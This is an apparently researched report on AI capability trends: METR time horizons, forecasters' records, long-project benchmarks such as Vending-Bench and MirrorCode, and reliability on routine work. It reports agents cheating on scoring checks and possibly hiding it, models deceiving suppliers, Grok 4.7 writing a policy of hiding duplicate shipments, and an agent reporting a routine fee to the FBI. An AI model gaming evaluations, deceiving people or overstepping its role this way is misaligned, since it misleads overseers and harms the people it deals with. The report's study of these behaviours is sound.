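| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the LessWrong post had expected to fade. METR's estimates of the doubling time have varied with the period and the task set:

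| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A rough calculation suggests that time horizons grew faster than the original trend, though not quite as fast as METR's latest rate. The longest horizon rose from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months, which means it doubled about every 4.2 months. Under the original seven-month trend, it would have reached only about 7 hours. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it rose from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 27. Over those 11 months, the original trend would have brought it to 16 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have brought it to 44. These comparisons combine results from different task sets, so they can't show whether growth slowed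 a little during 2026, but they make a full return to the old pace look unlikely.

Other measures also show faster progress since 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier models' results and testing how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, including METR's, a pair of straight lines worked best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems and showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on those conditions.

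Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported in July that Epoch AI's combined index of about 40 benchmarks was still following its faster trend. Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated again, according to METR's estimate for the company's own version of that index, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

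None of this shows how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that developers increased this training at about the same time as they began letting models reason at length and spend more compute on each answer. Ord had argued that the extra thinking accounted for most of the early gain. By July 2026, however, Wiblin's list of the year's main evidence included the point that extra thinking had mattered less than people believed. Wiblin had seen no better explanation for the agents of late 2025 than that more compute and reinforcement learning had worked again.

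The software around the model probably doesn't explain most of the growth. In January, METR moved its tests from one evaluation system to another and ran five models in both on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in the old system and 270 in the new one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 and 59. Two older models did significantly better in the old system, with GPT-4o scoring 9.2 minutes there and 6.0 in the new one. Differences of that size matter when comparing two similar models, but they are too small to explain an increase from one hour to 27.

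### How far the measure can be trusted

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR's revised set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Replacing the estimates with measured times would take a lot of skilled work. For example, having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, even if nobody failed.

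Small decisions about the analysis matter more when there are so few long tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the part of its calculation that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. The January revision lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the estimated growth faster, even though no new models were added.

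ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested what happens if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in these averages, for people's failed attempts and for tasks whose times were only estimated. Counting the failed attempts made the time horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

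The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor cancels out. If all the tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, a rise from 1 hour to 27 becomes a rise from 30 minutes to 13.5 hours, which is still 27-fold. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people. If it had, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR estimates, and its figures would understate the growth.

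Even with perfect timings, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons that start with GPT-4, whose horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes, but does little to explain the growth since March 2025, which took place above 30 minutes.

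Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. When they rescaled the models' estimated ability and plotted it directly, the chart was almost identical to METR's. But they warned that longer tasks could have their own flat or steep regions, which a standard analysis would miss.

Cheating could also inflate the figures. An agent may pass the automatic check without doing the work, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI model reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. METR explains on its page of current results that it uses language models, keyword searches and people to find suspicious attempts, and that several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In its January revision, METR also removed or altered tasks that were easy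 to cheat on. Any cheat that reviewers miss still counts as a success and makes the estimated horizon too long. If newer models are better at hiding their cheating, the growth would be overstated too, and repeating the statistical analysis would not reveal the error.

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, but METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. A critic writing in Transformer replied that the tests in those fields don't provide independent confirmation, because many also have guessed task times and unrealistic tasks, and developers train their models hard for all of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found far shorter horizons in data from real workplaces than METR's trend would suggest.

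Past growth can't show whether a slowdown is close. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowing. Until the data show a slowdown, tiny differences in the early results would change the estimated ceiling enormously.

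### How the forecasters did

Some forecasters expected reinforcement learning to bring faster gains than it did. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that developers would scale it up well enough for time horizons to reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's estimate at the time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that the year's faster growth might have been a one-time jump with o3, and lowered his probability of AI fully automating its own research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

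Greenblatt's new forecast, that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, turned out to be somewhat slow. Starting from GPT-5's original figure, it gives about 15 hours by November 2026, a little over half the longest horizon METR reported. Starting from the revised figure of 3.6 hours, which is based on a different version of METR's tasks, it gives 23 hours, which is much closer.

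On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra withdrew the prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

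Cotra relied on more than the noisy 12-hour estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. But METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours. Taken at face value, that figure makes the January forecast nearly right and the correction far too high. METR measured it on new and harder tasks, though, so it is an imperfect test of both numbers.

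Cotra also questioned whether time horizons of hundreds of hours would mean much. A month-long software project is easier to divide among a team than the debugging of one failing test. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore handle much larger projects by splitting them up, although someone still has to divide the work well.

The coding agents of late 2025 surprised other observers too. In October, Andrej Karpathy said that agents didn't work yet and would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin was just as surprised. Opinion shifted toward shorter timelines while he was preparing a video on why experts expected AI to take longer.

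Wiblin still found the evidence from 2026 less decisive than it first looked. Agents get unusually plentiful automatic feedback on software work, so their rapid progress there may be weak evidence about messier jobs. The success of coding agents also doesn't test the claim that reinforcement learning would become too expensive to scale.

### Verdict

You's claim about compute is arithmetically correct, because the compute used for one part of training can't grow faster than the total indefinitely. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders don't know whether reinforcement learning caught up on schedule. The slower progress that You thought might follow had not clearly appeared by November 2026.

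Ord's prediction that cheap scaling would end after about one more tenfold increase is *untested* for the same reason. Models kept improving quickly, but larger budgets, more efficient training, better base models or longer thinking could explain that. The evidence does count against the broader suggestion that developers may no longer be able to turn more compute into more capable models.

The LessWrong forecast of a slowdown beginning in 2026 was wrong according to METR's estimate, which put growth at about tenfold a year in November. The forecast also predicted a return to seven-month doubling during 2027, which is still untested.

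The fitted ceilings hold for the training recipes and models that produced them. They failed almost immediately as limits on reinforcement learning in general, because both teams raised performance by changing the recipe.

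## Keeping a long project on course

METR's longest horizon, 27 hours, is less than a working week. Running a business or writing a large program takes months, and some researchers doubted that agents could stay on course for that long, however well they handled each step. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, speculated that models lacked "long-term coherence". An agent with this weakness can write a sensible email and count its stock correctly, but after some weeks it forgets an order, misreads its situation or gives up.

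### A vending machine in February 2025

Backlund and Petersson, of the testing company Andon Labs, gave nine models a simulated business in which each step was easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It looks up wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for 10 days in a row.

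Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Claude increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

The breakdowns usually began when a wholesaler's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It got an error message, which it could have resolved by waiting a few hours and trying again. In one run Claude instead declared the business closed, treated the $2 daily fee as theft and reported it to the FBI. After a similar mistake, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of taking them, and used no tools for the remaining 1,300 or so messages.

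Longer input does not seem to explain the models' breakdowns. In most of the experiments, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, along with any notes it chose to look up. If growing input were the cause, sales should have stopped while this window was filling. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled the window after 51 days on average and kept selling until day 102, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 of runs in which the window took 111 days to fill. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

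This counts against input length as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so forgetting should cause failures after that point, and seven of the nine models did stop selling after their windows had filled. A test of different window sizes is better evidence against forgetting, because GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows even though they let it remember more. Self-conditioning may explain some of the breakdowns, since an agent whose recent history consists of its own complaints is likely to write another one.

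### A simulated year

Vending-Bench 2 extends the business to a full year and adds wholesalers who try to exploit the agent, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. In September, GPT-6 Sol took second place with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235, less than its predecessor.

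The consistency of the best model, Astra, matters more here than its average score. Andon Labs reports that score with a margin of ±$1,074 over five or six runs. Even if the margin is a standard error, which would allow the widest spread, no run can have ended below about $10,000. Astra therefore went through several simulated years without a collapse like those of 2025.

It still made only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, a figure reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Nobody has tested that estimate with a person, and weak bargaining or pricing could account for much of the gap. An agent that steadily pursues profit may still behave in ways its owner would not want. All three models in the September test deceived their suppliers, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

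*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger simulation that shows more clearly what agents still do badly. The agent manages 20 machines from one warehouse for 180 days, choosing among 1,372 products and paying for every restocking visit. Five models were run three times each, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan. But only GPT-6.1 Sol, averaging 309,000 yuan, beat a program that followed fixed inventory rules and made 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

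In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues warn that changing conditions may have contributed, so this doesn't prove that the agents got worse. But some of the records show agents repeating mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse held only three units. It corrected the plan, then submitted the same impossible plan on day 168 and corrected it again. Kimi K3 placed an identical order for 21 products six times. It bought 80 more units of one product that hadn't sold during that period, although the warehouse already held 2,158.

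Andon Labs has also begun letting agents devise and run real businesses. In December, the page for its *Make Me a Million-Bench* showed several, such as Same Day Funeral Programs, that had made at most four sales each and were losing money. It is too early to conclude much from these results, which depend on the business idea as well as on how well the agent stays on course.

### Programs that would take a person weeks

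Agents did much better on long software projects. The projects of weeks or months that Cotra cited in March 2026 included a browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions for a processor. Agents had also moved a very large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, and individual successes like these don't show how often agents fail at such projects. Measuring that requires a fixed set of tasks and a fixed pass mark.

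Epoch AI and METR built such a test, MirrorCode, and launched it in full in June 2026. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program, such as a compression tool or a programming-language interpreter. It can read the documentation and run the original on any input, but it can't see the original's code or use the internet. Each of the 25 programs has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent can't see about a third of those tests. The new program's output must match the original's exactly on every test.

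One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while a person without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They still failed under the benchmark's rule, because they missed one test of a rarely used date command.

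Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall success rate, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs, which Epoch AI believes would take a person months. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that agents had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and had failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though it may have helped.

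### Why software went so much further

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt proposed that the type of task explains the difference. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, the best models publicly available on 1 March seemed to have a 50% horizon of between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's ordinary suite, while Greenblatt had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

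METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, gives a sense of the scale:

| Kind of task | Horizon relative to METR's suite | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check, few new ideas | 20 times as long | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
| METR's suite | the same | 12 hours |
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | a third to a half as long | 4 to 6 hours |

Only the middle figure comes from a benchmark. The others are Greenblatt's estimates, based on demonstrations, some of them unpublished, and on experiments with a scaffold Greenblatt had written. In two of the experiments, agents worked on software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind the agents to keep going. Greenblatt put the 90% horizon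 much lower than the 50% figures, at hours or days.

Greenblatt gave two reasons why it helps to have checks that are easy to run. Developers can use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, so models get direct practice on tasks that have such checks. An agent can also use them while it works. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and adds more tests, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the project.

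Repeated testing can greatly reduce errors. Suppose a program must get 2,000 details right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time on its first try. About 100 details will be wrong, and the chance of a perfect program is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴. If each round of testing finds and fixes 80% of the remaining faults, the expected number falls to 20, then 4, 0.8 and 0.16. After four rounds, the chance of a perfect program is about 85%. A vending agent that orders too much stock gets no immediate feedback, and may learn of the mistake only when the goods expire.

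Greenblatt's comparison of different kinds of task suggests that testing during the work matters more than practice in training. Developers can check the results of some tasks that the agent can't check itself, so models should get the full benefit of training on them. Yet Greenblatt thought that agents did much worse on these tasks than on ones they could check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody could check easily. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement, but an experiment could test it by having agents do the same tasks with and without the means to check their work.

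Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. The parts of a simple browser game that takes a day to build constantly affect each other, but a month-long project has more parts that can be built separately, such as an online shop's checkout and its stock records. Some agents could therefore manage the project by dividing the work and keeping records, while others built the parts.

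Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that no task list captures. Dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needed that sense might take two months. Some long tasks may also be impossible to divide, such as a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture. A colleague of Cotra's therefore proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since adding people shortens a project only if the work can be divided.

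These explanations are compatible, and MirrorCode fits all of them. The original program shows the right output for any input, developers could easily create similar training tasks, and a toolkit with 40 commands is already divided into parts. MirrorCode is therefore weak evidence about work that lacks these advantages. A reply on METR's behalf to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* acknowledged that its tasks had turned out less representative of METR's ordinary suite.

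### The same model in different scaffolds

A long project produces far more text than a model can read at once, so every scaffold for long projects needs a way to shorten the record. The usual method is *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary when the context window is nearly full. Agents may also keep notes in files, or pass work to other agents that start with an empty window.

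*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of training and scaffolding separately on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run. The plain scaffold, Claude Code, works in one long session with compaction. The elaborate one splits the work into stages with separate sessions. One session studies the original program and records its behavior, another writes new code from those notes, and a review session runs both programs and lists the differences. Writing and review alternate for up to five rounds. If the new code no longer compiles after a retry, the scaffold restores the last version that compiled.

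The group also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that had passed enough tests. The table shows the average share of each program's tests that the new version passed:

| Model | Plain scaffold | Staged scaffold | Gain from stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.9% | 55.7% | 20.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | 42.8% | 56.3% | 13.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.7% | 59.0% | 1.3 points |

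Fine-tuning Qwen added 8 points in the plain scaffold but only half a point in the staged one, so the staged scaffold mostly supplied what the training would have added. The staged scaffold did little for DeepSeek's model, which scored higher in the plain scaffold than either version of Qwen did in the staged one. The fine-tuning trained Qwen to imitate a stronger model, and reinforcement learning might have had a different effect.

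The gain from the staged scaffold seems to have come mainly from repeated review. With one round of writing, the fine-tuned model had the notes and the separate sessions but scored 43.5%, barely more than in the plain scaffold. Three rounds raised the score to 54.1%. The extra rounds also gave the model more computing time, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that time from the effect of the reviews.

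None of these combinations fully reproduced more than one of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced none in another simple scaffold, yet it led MirrorCode with a 56% success rate. MirrorCode gives agents example tests and a much larger budget, which would help an agent that works by testing and repairing. But the programs also differ, so the comparison only suggests that the tests and budget explain the gap.

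Other comparisons of one model in two scaffolds differ on how much the scaffold matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, in the benchmark's default scaffold. Willison reports that it scored 99.9% at a lower cost in a scaffold that kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did not do significantly better in Claude Code than in METR's own scaffold, according to the same forum post about METR's benchmark. Greenblatt thought that scaffolding becomes important when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window, which would reconcile the two results if the games produce records that long.

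Notes help only if the agent uses them. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up. In a reliability study covered in the next section, memory scaffolds did not help at all. Greenblatt's scaffold coordinated several agents, and changing its settings and prompts made surprisingly little difference to the results. MAKER stayed on course for a million steps, but people had decided in advance how to divide the task.

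### Newer models in the same scaffold

MirrorCode provides the best evidence that models have improved at long projects independently of their scaffolds. Epoch AI runs every model in the same simple scaffold, a loop with a command line, a text editor, a tool for running the visible tests, and compaction. According to the developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%. The shared scaffold can't explain the difference, although newer models may make better use of it.

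*AutoVend* also used the same scaffold for all its models, with compaction and a notebook, and the best model finished with more than three times as much as the worst. But neither test shows what reinforcement learning contributed, and no public experiment has compared the same model before and after that training on projects of this length.

### How failures change with length

Success rates alone don't show whether longer tasks produce more of the same errors or different ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (April 2026) by gradually lengthening tasks. They inserted extra steps into operating-system and database tasks, and joined several web or simulated robot tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. The model's labels had closely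 matched a human's on a sample of 40.

As tasks grew longer, success rates held steady or declined gently at first, then fell sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extra subtasks in web and robot tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks. Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures became dominant in the longer tasks. In a typical planning failure, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. In a memory failure, an agent told to buy only new goods adds a refurbished item to the cart after a long search. The instruction is often still in the context window when this happens, so a larger window wouldn't necessarily help.

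They concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to solve these problems, and called for better planning, checking and memory around the model. The evidence for this is weak. Their plots of success against task length cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so they can't show how quickly the weakness shrinks as models improve. Their main chart of failure types also compares subject areas instead of task lengths, which makes it hard to judge how much failure types shifted with length.

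The business simulations suggest that the worst failures changed as models improved. In early 2025, an agent could misread one delivery and never recover. By late 2026, agents kept trading for the whole simulated period but repeated bad orders and made plans their stock couldn't support. Greenblatt saw something similar in software, where agents chose poor priorities and considered themselves finished too soon, but these faults did limited damage because the agents could keep working and testing.

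### Verdict

The limit has risen for software whose results are easy to check, and agents now rebuild programs that would take a person weeks. Newer models do much better than older ones in the same simple scaffold, which contradicts the idea that better models wouldn't help. Still, every model tested on MirrorCode failed on the largest programs. Greenblatt predicted that horizons on such tasks would reach years to decades by the end of 2026, and no published measurement yet shows whether they have.

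The limit on other long work has also risen, but almost all the evidence comes from simulated businesses. In early 2025, no model could reliably run one for a few simulated months without collapse. GPT-6 Astra has since avoided collapse in every reported run of a simulated year. The models in *AutoVend* stayed in business but didn't get much better at running one. Most still made less money than a fixed set of rules, and some repeated mistakes they had already corrected.

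The claim that agents need help from a scaffold to stay on course is harder to settle. All the long runs with published details relied on compaction or notes, because the record was too long for the model to read at once. Some of that help is very simple, and a stronger model gained little from a more elaborate version. No one has yet tested whether a trained model could manage its own memory over months of work without compaction or other outside help.

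## Reliability on routine work

The best model on the year-long vending simulation never collapsed, but an office needs its ordinary invoices and reports to be right nearly every time. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy estimated that agents as dependable as an employee were about a decade away, although models were by then very good at competition mathematics.

A forecast like this can mean that reliability has a ceiling, so agents take on harder and harder work but keep failing at the same rate on easy work. It can also mean that reliability lags, so failures on a given kind of job become rare only well after agents first manage to do it.

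### The same task eight times

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that this does not show whether the model will succeed every time, which a business needs to know. They use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Pass@k, the measure in the dispute over base models, requires only one success. In an earlier test they cite, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was 25%.

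GPT-4o's drop from 61% success on a single attempt to 25% on eight in a row is large, but much smaller than random failure would produce. If it had a 61% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 1.9% of the time (0.61⁸). The 25% figure means that it almost always succeeded at some of the tasks and often failed the others.

GPT-5 showed the same pattern on METR tasks near its horizon, always passing about a third and always failing another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, it completes 50% of the tasks on a single attempt and about 33% every time in eight attempts. If its failures were purely random, it would complete 0.4% of the tasks all eight times.

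An employer who knows which jobs an agent always fails can avoid giving it those jobs. If the agent fails at random, someone has to check every job.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Ord's constant-hazard model fixes the ratio between a model's 80% horizon, the task length it completes 80% of the time, and its 50% horizon:

0.8 = 2^(−t/T), so t/T = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32

The measured gaps are wider. Ord gave a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for two later models as they stood in August 2025, before METR revised its tasks:

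| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

A wide gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can arise simply because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model, even if the agent is no more erratic than Ord's model assumes. In the earlier example, half of all tasks have a half-life of 8 hours for the agent and the other half have one of 30 minutes. Its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, almost exactly o3's figures. The agent fails at a constant rate within each kind of task, but it reaches 80% success overall only when tasks are short enough that it usually completes the hard kind too.

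A risk of failure that falls as the task goes on would widen the gap as well.

GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also less certain than its 50% horizon, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range. A small improvement, or changes to a few tasks, could therefore shift the 80% horizon considerably.

An 80% success rate is far below what most employers expect of routine work. The table extends two curves to higher success rates. One assumes a constant failure rate, and the other is the type METR uses, drawn through both of GPT-5's horizons.

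| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve through GPT-5's two horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min |
| 95% | 10 min | 4 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 30 seconds |

The lower rows, including the last, are extrapolations rather than measurements. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because faulty tasks would heavily affect the result. In a set of 100 tasks, one impossible task would account for the entire 1% of allowed failures.

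METR says the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, agents should reach each higher success rate a roughly constant time after they reach 50% on tasks of the same length. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach 80% success about nine months after reaching 50%. They would reach 99% almost two and a half years after reaching 50%, if the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape that far out.

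The ratios above fell from 0.25 to 0.18 within a few months in 2025, which would mean the lag was growing. The mismatch between Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons in February 2026 also suggested this, but these are only a few noisy estimates.

### Ten models on 396 tasks

Khanal and colleagues directly tested how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided evenly among four length categories, from tasks that take a person under 5 minutes to tasks that take over 2 hours. A short document task might be to convert a table from one file format to another. A very long one is to combine five interlinked technical specifications into one and resolve their contradictions. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

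Each task has three to six weighted parts, so an agent can earn partial credit. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

The average partial score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to reliability across different kinds of work. A longer document task may mostly add pages to process in the same way, whereas a longer software task has more parts that can break one another.

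The models' rankings also changed by several places between medium and very long tasks. A company that picks a model by its results on half-hour tasks may not get the best one for tasks that take an afternoon.

Two of the study's other measures are harder to interpret. One is the ratio of the variance in success among long tasks to the variance among short ones. It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model either always or never completes a given task. If it completes a share p of the tasks, the variance is p(1 − p). A strong model that completes 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones has variances of 0.09 and 0.25, a ratio of 2.8. A weak model that completes 50% of short tasks and 15% of long ones has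 a ratio of about 0.5. Its results vary less among long tasks because it fails most of them.

The other measure is meant to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sensible progress. It calculates the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls and flags a sudden rise to a high level. The entropy ranges from zero, when all five calls are to the same tool, to 1.61, when each is to a different tool. By this measure, the strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the study attributes to their more ambitious strategies. The team set the thresholds using runs that people had labeled as meltdowns. However, the study counts repeating the same tool call as one form of meltdown, and the method would miss an agent doing that because its entropy is zero. It would also miss o3-mini's 1,300 messages without a tool call in the first Vending-Bench, and it might flag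 a capable agent that switches between tools for good reasons.

One of the two scaffolds was a basic loop of reasoning and acting, and the other added a memory of earlier events. The memory did not raise partial scores on long tasks for any of the ten models, and it lowered them for some. This is evidence against simple memory as a remedy for unreliability, though a scaffold that made agents check their work might have done better.

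All ten were open models available by spring 2026, so their scores are little evidence of how the best models performed at the end of the year. Three attempts per task are also too few to establish high reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all three attempts 73% of the time, so it will often look as dependable as one that succeeds 99% of the time.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

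Benchmarks use tasks that somebody wrote for the purpose. OpenAI has published figures on the work its own research staff give to coding agents, which include the unclear requests and awkward systems of a real workplace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates that the company released in November for success without human help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The last two come from drawing METR's type of curve through them, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

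| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 min | 16 min |

On this reading, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew, a pattern people call capability without reliability. But the last row is extrapolated far outside the ranges used to calculate it, so small errors in the data can change it a lot. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 28 minutes, more than double the March figure.

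Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write code for running models and serving them to users, so an average of the two describes neither well.

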